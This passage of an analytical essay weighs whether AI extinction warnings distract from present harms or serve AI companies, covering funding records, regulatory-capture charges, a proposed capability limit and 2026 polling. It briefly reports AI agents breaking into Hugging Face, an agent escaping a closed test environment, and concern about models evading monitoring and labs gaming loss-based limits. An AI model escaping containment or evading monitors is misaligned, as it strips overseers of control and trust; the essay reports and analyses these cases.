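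The analysis has a larger gap. The four effects come mostly from critics who suspect the companies, but Richards and colleagues' argument needs none of them. It requires only that attention and money are limited and that some of what goes to extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms. Refuting the first premise therefore does not refute their version, and the reply to it depends on what actually happened to attention and money.

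### Money, laws and searches

The funding records are patchy, and most come from 2023, when the warnings first reached a large public. They don't show work on present harms losing funding. The Ford Foundation is a major supporter of organisations that do this work. In 2021 it granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it granted $1.33 million over three. That is an increase from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, though they gave no timetable.

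Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings of that spring. The figures also don't show what the organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The third version concerns people as well as money. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some critics say the field of AI safety has been better at recruiting students and placing people in government. Grant figures don't measure this, and it may be the more serious complaint because an expert takes longer to replace than a grant.

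Members of the US Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes between June and November 2023, after that spring's warnings. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so these bills show only that legislators had not forgotten the issues. The best evidence that talk of extinction does distract from present harms is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November, where three of the four discussions of risks dealt with matters related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers answered that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others.

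According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, international AI conferences concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but governments moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. Brookings approves of the change because it thinks policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, though it also wants them to understand the existential ones. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, we would expect governments to have done more about those harms once they lost interest in extinction.

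Google searches are a rougher measure of attention. After the spring of 2023, searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more frequent than before, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a statistical model meant to separate interest in existential risk from general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk goes with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender, and with a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is surely false, and people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

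The autumn of 2026 provided another rough test. Lennard suspected that the executives' warnings would draw attention away from data centres and classrooms. Yet two months later, Luccioni and LaCroix judged opposition to data centres to be among the most bipartisan issues of the midterm elections. That opposition might have been stronger without the warnings, but it clearly persisted through the largest wave of them so far.

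Together, these records make it unlikely that talk of extinction diverted much money or lawmaking from present harms in 2023, but they are much too coarse to rule out a small diversion.

### Blaming the machine

None of this evidence addresses Ball's subtler charge that stories of AI escaping control misdirect responsibility. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead blamed poor security at OpenAI. She said that the company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched the agents off at any time had they been paying attention.

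Readers can accept all of that and still worry, because the agents did something their makers had not wanted and the makers failed to notice in time. Many stories about losing control of AI begin the same way. But Ball is right that word choice affects who is held responsible, because nobody can sue a machine. Warnings of extinction don't have to describe AI as a rogue machine. Coxon blamed two companies by name, and the November statement against Anthropic was about the company's conduct.

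### Whether the two concerns conflict

Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also argue that the dangers are connected. If algorithms that keep people on their phones are contributing to a mental-health crisis, that crisis will make it harder for society to cope with every other threat. And some near-term dangers, such as criminals using a language model to help develop weapons of mass destruction, are visible only to people who follow the newest systems closely. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

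The idea is older than ChatGPT. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) took the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which may not kill everyone but could push governments to develop or use weapons that might.

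They argue that AI systems can be risk factors without being superintelligent or even as capable as a person. For example, American fear of falling behind China in AI may lead both countries to neglect safety, build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers, including nuclear war. They also discuss companies that have grown strong enough to resist governments, which leaves states poorly placed to regulate more dangerous technology. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make internet platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

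Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much any of these factors adds to the risk. Their argument also has a drawback for campaigners against present harms, because judging harms by whether they could contribute to extinction gives the lowest priority to those that couldn't. Someone arrested because of a faulty face match has a complaint whether or not the arrest makes a catastrophe more likely. The connection to extinction gives people who fear it a reason to care about some present harms, but it can't replace the ordinary reasons for caring about all of them.

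Bristow and colleagues think the division into "ethics" and "alignment" camps is mostly a stereotype. Members of both camps don't trust companies to regulate themselves, want stronger rules and support many of the same proposals. Many people, such as open-source developers and computer-security specialists, belong to neither. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims where possible, including the claim that the camps compete for money and attention.

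They also identify two disagreements that such tests would not resolve. People in the alignment camp think that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while those in the ethics camp consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The camps also tend to hold different values. The first wants to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the second gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

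These disagreements make the argument about distraction hard to settle, because calling something a distraction implies that it matters less than what it displaces. Moving some money from work on biased software to preventing extinction would be sensible if the chance of extinction were one in ten, but even a small shift would be a waste if the chance were one in a billion. Two people could therefore agree on how much attention had moved and still disagree about whether the shift was a mistake.

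### Whose harms count

Bristow and colleagues report a further objection, related to Margaret Mitchell's remark about privilege. Some people suspect that the rich and powerful fear extinction because it is one of the few harms from AI that could reach them. Everyday harms fall first on others, such as the contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI.

In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) develop this objection on behalf of the Global South, the poorer countries that mostly buy AI from elsewhere. They argue that any judgement about the "worst case" is "epistemically and culturally relative". Fear of superintelligence depends on a particular idea of intelligence, and people who start from Ubuntu, an African tradition of moral thought, would describe intelligence very differently from American developers. Gwagwa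 and Mollema describe a worst case they consider more realistic, in which there is no international agreement and a few rich countries and companies write the rules for everyone. The rest of the world then depends on how those countries and companies understand its needs.

Gwagwa and Mollema call one result cultural imposition. They quote African scholars who warn that chatbots with a gender could bring foreign expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule eroded the rights women had held there. The other is hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for when a group's experience goes unrecognised because the group has had no part in shaping the ideas people use to understand it. A regulator may then have no category for the harm. As a remedy, they want countries to agree through the United Nations on what counts as a serious benefit or harm, and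 then on common standards.

The claim about relativity is weak when applied to extinction itself, which would be as bad in Nairobi as in San Francisco, but much stronger when applied to the sacrifices needed to prevent it. A worldwide limit on training large models would also bind countries that have never built one, and a few governments would have decided for them how much medicine or economic growth to give up for safety. The claim also applies to lists of present harms. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article mentions hate speech in languages other than English, but several of its examples come from the United States, including the policing of Black and Indigenous families and the Hollywood strikes. A government that stopped working on extinction and addressed the harms on that list instead could still overlook most of what worries Gwagwa and Mollema.

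## Do the warnings serve the companies that build the models?

Gwagwa and Mollema fear a future in which a few rich countries and companies write the rules for everyone. Other critics suspect that talk of extinction already helps the companies write those rules and make money. When Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread in September 2026, Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called such announcements a proven way to "build market hype and influence the trajectory of government regulations".

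Her sentence contains two charges. According to the first, the warnings are marketing, since a product that could end the world sounds worth buying and investing in. The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Here, companies would use fear to obtain costly safety rules that smaller rivals and the makers of open models can't meet. A company could succeed at one and fail at the other, because it would have to persuade customers and investors for the first and legislators for the second.

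### Fear as a sales pitch

In the spring of 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about public panics over technology, argued in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that frightening people was part of how OpenAI sold itself. She collected Sam Altman's more alarming remarks, such as his description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us". She also quoted Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about scaring off customers.

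The idea comes from an earlier argument about Facebook. Many people believed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the site to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this belief helped Facebook, because advertisers would want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thinks talk of superintelligence appeals to investors and future employees in the same way.

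Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not Coxon or Dario Amodei intends them to, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The AI companies need enormous sums and have yet to show that their business works, so they have to convince people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. He jokes that if it can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Undark in 2023 that fear of the technology easily becomes fear of being left behind. A business worries that its competitors will adopt AI first, and a government worries about China.

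Confirming the charge would require evidence that investors or buyers value an AI product more after hearing it is dangerous. Evidence that companies warn most when they need money would also support it. The charge would look weaker if warnings drove investors away, or if the companies with the most to sell said there was nothing to fear.

### Vinsel's "criti-hype"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a related complaint about critics of technology. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a seller's exaggerated claims and reinforces them. When a seller claims that a product will transform the world, the critic accepts this and adds that the transformation will be terrible. The public then hears the seller's claim from someone who seems to have no reason to flatter the company, which makes it more believable. Vice later invited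 Vinsel to apply the argument to predictions of AI doom.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their makers claim, shows how this could lead to bad law. One example is software that supposedly reads people's emotions. If campaigners demand a ban on using it at protests because it would reveal what protesters feel, they concede that it works. Its makers can then keep selling it to employers and the police for other purposes, with a better reputation than before.

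Vinsel's argument is strong where the seller's claim is false. It applies less well to large generative models, which do much of what their makers promised and some things that sceptics had ruled out. When Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview could hack software, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could, at least against weak defences, so people who repeated the warning weren't spreading hype. Critics sometimes have to concede that a technology is powerful, as campaigners against nuclear weapons did. Whether warnings about superintelligence are criti-hype depends on whether anyone can build it, which critics and campaigners dispute.

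### Who warns and who reassures

Most of the largest technology companies play down the dangers of AI, which we would not expect if fear sold it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos has called the danger overhyped. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, although his chief technology officer signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that year. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the company evidently didn't need warnings from Huang to attract investors.

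But these companies were already rich and famous. A young laboratory that needs to raise billions of dollars might gain more from a dramatic story, and the best-known corporate warnings came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Altman's record only partly supports the charge that the warnings are marketing. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when OpenAI was raising far more money, he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. If he gave the warnings mainly to raise money, it is odd that he dropped them as the sums grew. A cynic could answer that he needed fear to get noticed and reassurance once he had customers, but that theory needs other evidence, such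 as an internal plan, because it would explain both the warnings and their absence.

Paid advertising is a more direct record of what companies think will sell. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials present AI as a way to organise book clubs and write eulogies. Companies therefore seem to choose convenience as their paid message, though commercials are aimed at the public and investors may respond to something else.

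Many of the people who give these warnings don't work for the companies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics, and neither depends on chatbot sales. The fears are also older than the companies. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI was founded. This history weakens Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that extinction is a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking as earlier sources of the story, and neither ran an AI company. His more plausible claim is that the industry exploited an existing fear. He thinks it cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, so journalists now treat its employees as the natural judges of the danger.

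Academics and campaigners have their own interests. Weiss-Blatt accuses some of them of making panic their product, and notes that Elon Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in 2021. A charity that depends on donors' fear has a reason to sustain it. But this motive is different from wanting to sell AI, and the institute has since called for a ban on what the leading companies are trying to build.

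### Coxon's shares and the stock market

Coxon insisted in his thread that it was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* gives the best evidence for this. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before their shares vest and become their own property, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

He still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer, and a determined sceptic could say that he stood to gain from damaging its rival. But he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and within days OpenAI's shares became harder to sell. *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Altman announced that weekend that the company was pausing its plan to offer shares to the public. Barmann infers that the leadership thought it was a bad time to chase profits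 because so many people had become afraid of the product. Other considerations may have contributed, but a successful sales campaign would probably not lead a company to delay selling its shares.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of his sincerity but little evidence about the executives he left behind, who kept their shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement that the company was not safe. Fear had evidently not made a sale impossible. It is hard to tell whether it raised or lowered the price, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast and nobody can observe the same company without its warnings.

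The company had also warned its investors. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues that a company should not disclose a risk of catastrophe to humanity and then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate that risk or stop the product. But such a disclosure is nearly worthless as evidence of motive. American law requires a company that sells shares to describe the important risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out, so a company might disclose the risk whether it believed the warnings or only feared lawsuits.

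We can learn more from what a company gives up. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. This should make it easier to put safety before profit if shareholders object. But the founders and the trust have to want to do so. As an example of how such a plan can fail, Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure.

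### Costly rules and smaller rivals

In George Stigler's classic theory of regulatory capture, an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler and argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the people they regulate. Companies often promote their own internal practices as a standard for everybody, knowing that poorer competitors or those with a different kind of system will struggle to comply.

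Large companies have the advantage because many safety requirements cost about the same whatever the size of the company. If the law required tests that cost $5 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on each model, while one with $10 million would spend half. A rule that required developers to monitor users or be able to withdraw a model would also exclude open release, however much the developer could spend, because a developer can do neither once it has published a model for anyone to download.

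The best evidence of regulatory capture would be companies lobbying for rules that mainly burden smaller competitors, or opposing exemptions for those competitors. It would be evidence against capture if companies fought binding rules or supported rules that bound only themselves.

### Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

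Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. 404 Media quotes his description of the technology as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". This description doesn't propose a rule, though a sceptic could understandably call it hype because it makes the product sound grand. Sacks's post didn't identify any rule that would hurt start-ups and spare Anthropic.

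Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. Sacks had an interest too, because venture capitalists invest in the start-ups that such rules might burden. Neither this interest nor Anthropic's profits refutes either man's argument.

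AI companies have taken different positions on safety legislation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is hard to explain if they wanted safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed a milder successor. The strictest requirements of that bill apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption that a company trying to shut out start-ups would not want.

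Capture doesn't have to work through start-ups, though. The 2025 law largely requires things that Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety policy, which matches the pattern in *Law Proofing the Future*. But an honest company would also adopt the precautions it believes in and then want its competitors to adopt them. To tell the two apart, I'd need to see Anthropic support a rule that was expensive for Anthropic, or oppose one that was expensive only for others.

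Sacks's version of the charge also leaves out a way companies can profit without any new rules. Calo suspects that companies prefer a distant threat because addressing it with workshops and donations to friendly laboratories costs far less than correcting biased systems. Bristow and colleagues list a similar complaint, that companies can appear to call for regulation while avoiding it for "lesser" technologies, which include most of what they sell. Opposing a bill on present models is consistent with this. Calo points out that Altman, who signed the statement on extinction, had also warned the European Union that OpenAI might leave if its rules became too burdensome. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that chief executives benefit whenever people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

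When companies ask governments for lighter rules, however, they tend to warn instead that a foreign rival will win. This argument works just as well for a company that dismisses the risk of extinction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies use rivalry between countries as a reason for regulatory relief and offer voluntary cooperation in exchange. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed partnerships with the government on security.

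If Anthropic meant its warnings as a strategy for capturing the federal government, the strategy had gone badly by the summer of 2026. The warnings drew a public attack from an adviser to the president, and eight months later the White House forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

### How a sincere warning can pay

Calo thinks that most of the people who signed the statement on extinction were genuinely worried, but that the industry could still benefit. Somebody who expects AI to become immensely powerful has a reason to fear it and also a reason to invest in it. An investor who hears the warning can accept the prediction about AI's power without sharing the fear.

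Competition can produce the same result without any plan. Suppose the founders of ten laboratories all say what they honestly think, and investors prefer the ones who expect AI to change everything. Those laboratories grow, and a few years later the leaders of the largest companies talk about extinction. Investors have then helped determine whose opinions the public hears, even though no founder lied.

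A profitable warning is therefore poor evidence of sincerity, because honest and cynical executives alike would give it. A warning that leaves the person giving it worse off, as Coxon's did, is better evidence of sincerity, but neither kind shows whether the danger is real.

### The proposal for agreed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score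 of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

This promise is easy to make. Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post also tells investors that superintelligence is on its way. But OpenAI has given something up for its position, if its own account is right. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published the company's perplexity scores, acknowledging in a passage quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

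The charge of regulatory capture fits the proposal badly in one respect, because a limit on models' abilities would stop whichever company reached it first and give smaller companies time to catch up. But the limit would also spare the leaders an expensive race against each other, and a safeguard that depends on monitoring could rule out open models once they reached the same level of ability.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published his company's curve, but identified three problems with basing a limit on pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he said that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker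 model first. He also said that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable, and escape the limit at almost no cost.

The remaining problem is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

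Kaplan had little reason to explain how easily a laboratory could cheat if the two companies only wanted to look responsible. His answer makes it harder to present an empty agreement as a real one. It could also serve Anthropic, since a measure chosen by a rival might favour that rival. But OpenAI's scores come from its own test data, so they can't be used to tell which company a common limit would stop first. The proposal will be easier to judge once it sets a numerical limit, because a limit far above anything the companies plan to build would give them good publicity without restricting them. It would be very hard to explain the proposal as salesmanship if the limit kept a finished and profitable model off the market.

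## What does the public hear and believe?

Several research teams have studied what the public hears about AI through content analysis, collecting large numbers of articles, videos, posts or interviews and classifying what each contains. They found much more enthusiasm, and much more worry about everyday failures, than critics who accuse AI companies and campaigners of fearmongering suggest. These critics tend to assume that the public hears about extinction all the time. Extinction does get a lot of time on at least one popular podcast.

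### News, social media and podcasts

People heard mostly good things about using language models for health. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 English-language items on the subject from the two years after ChatGPT's release: 2,254 news articles, 634 press releases about research, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos and 12,054 Reddit posts. They scored the emotional words in each item from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), with 50 as neutral. On average, news was neutral and the other channels were positive, with YouTube and TikTok the most positive. The tone became more favourable over the two years.

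Emotional words are a rough guide to opinion, since an article about cancer will contain grim words whatever its writer thinks of AI. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model check whether each item mentioned any of four kinds of risk. Of the news articles, 79% mentioned a risk to the quality of information, such as invented answers or biased output, and 62% mentioned a risk to individuals, such as losing a job or relying too much on a chatbot. The model's labels matched human ones only fairly well, so these shares are approximate.

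Zhou and colleagues conclude that public discussion of risk is inadequate. This seems true of TikTok and Reddit, where people seldom mentioned risks, but too harsh on newspapers, which mentioned them in most articles. Their complaint about explanations is better founded, because fewer than 3% of news articles explained how a language model produces its text. Readers learned that a chatbot could be wrong but not why.

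Human extinction was not one of the four kinds of risk, so the study can't show how often people heard about it. An earlier study of news around the world, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that coverage of AI's risks concentrated on society, law and rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that the share of coverage given to each kind of risk differs between countries, except for privacy and security. Researchers agree that coverage of AI has increased sharply, but *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) describes mixed results on whether a newspaper's politics affects how it presents AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes an analysis of 30 years of New York Times articles that found both growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for better health care.

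Extinction is much more prominent on the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews many people who build or study AI. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract what guests concluded about AI's risks and effects in all 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 (about 11%) concerned existential risk. The paper also sorts the conclusions by attitude, and extinction is the only one of the three subjects below on which pessimists outnumbered optimists.

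| Subject | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 106 (51%) | 16 (8%) | 87 (42%) |
| Jobs | 36 (30%) | 18 (15%) | 66 (55%) |
| Human relationships | 29 (30%) | 33 (34%) | 36 (37%) |

A regular listener would have heard slightly more pessimism than optimism about extinction, and very little in between. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction contradicted each other in 82% of possible pairs, compared with 26% for conclusions about relationships. Most of the underlying disagreements were about causes and forecasts, such as whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and few were about values or current facts.

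One podcast is a poor sample of what the public hears, because its host chooses the guests and its listeners choose to spend hours on the subject. These counts also stop six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread.

### From 27% to 73%

In 2026, pollsters reported that anywhere from 27% to 73% of Americans feared extinction by AI, but they asked different questions and counted different answers. The low figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, which its director of political data describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The high figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a figure between the two, from an online poll that Public First ran for Politico.

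| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | AI is "almost certain" to destroy humanity eventually | 17% |
| Public First | same | The risk is "significant" or greater | 37% |
| Public First | same | The risk is moderate or greater | 63% |
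| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | adults nationwide | Very concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% |
| Quinnipiac | same | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The same person might tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned. The same belief would then put them in the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%.

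The outcomes also differ. AI could "potentially threaten" human survival without causing extinction, because people could overcome the threat, so more respondents can agree with the weaker claim. The threat could also come from people using AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but "harm" could mean anything from a few injuries to human extinction.

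The Argument ran its poll before the September warnings and the others ran theirs afterwards, so some of the gap could reflect a change of opinion. But the gap can be explained without one, because the share in the Public First poll alone ranges from 17% to 63% depending on which answers the pollster adds together.

People will also call almost any disaster "somewhat likely" if a pollster names it. In a YouGov survey of nine possible causes of extinction, 44% considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. The alien figure suggests that people can give this answer without much conviction.

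The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) tried to find out how much people's stated concern about AI depended on the question. On 14 April 2023, less than two weeks after a YouGov poll in which 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, it asked 2,444 American adults different questions. About 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Only about 4% chose AI as the most likely threat to humanity's existence, and an estimated 72% of adults worried about AI little or not at all. The YouGov respondents may have been honest about their concern, but many had probably not been thinking about extinction until someone asked.

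What the public seems to want done also depends on the answers a poll offers. Public First offered a choice between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring great benefits. Pausing won by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Apparently, some people who would choose a pause over continuing prefer a slowdown when it is an option. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

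Journalists can lose all these distinctions in a headline. Futurism headlined its report on the Public First poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), but that majority had said only that the risk was at least moderate. When YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked people that spring to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared". The September warnings may have raised the share who are scared, but the Public First poll doesn't show that they did.

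### A danger that few voters rank highly

The Argument's poll also asked voters which issues mattered most to them, and only 6% put AI in their top two. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely.

Jain and a colleague suggest that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little sign of how much the ruling would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. This is only partly reassuring for people who want action, because a crisis caused by AI might come too late to be a useful warning.

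Other polls also suggest that AI seems remote to people. In YouGov's poll that spring, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected a negative effect on their own lives. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, 19% thought it would affect them a lot.

People may also think politicians can do little about extinction, or expect it to be centuries away. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film "Terminator", and added that he had no way to control where AI was going. A voter who thinks like this has a good reason to rank other issues higher. Many of the 27% may also not have firmly believed what they told the pollster, since someone who expected humanity to die out soon would presumably care more about that than about the price of petrol.

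Distrust of the people giving the warnings doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the Public First poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the same leaders. These results are compatible, because people can believe that executives fear a technology and still not trust them with it.

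Zhou and colleagues use agenda-setting, the theory that the media have more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they conclude. AI's low rank in June suggests either that extinction had not yet received much coverage or that the theory works poorly for a danger nobody can see. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they measured belief and not what people would vote on. Nobody has published a repeat of the top-two question since Coxon's thread, so it is unclear whether AI ranks higher now.

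### What the September warnings changed

Measuring the effect of the warnings requires answers to the same survey question from before and after them. Such data are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single point in time.

Two polls from 2026 can't show whether the warnings changed public opinion, because the pollsters offered different answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held that view in February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in a late-September AP-NORC poll thought so. But 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast", "about right"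 or "too slow". The share who thought AI was moving too fast is therefore nearly unchanged if we count everyone, but falls from 75% to about 65% if we count only people with an opinion.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points higher than in April 2025. When Quinnipiac repeated the question on 30 September, the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance.

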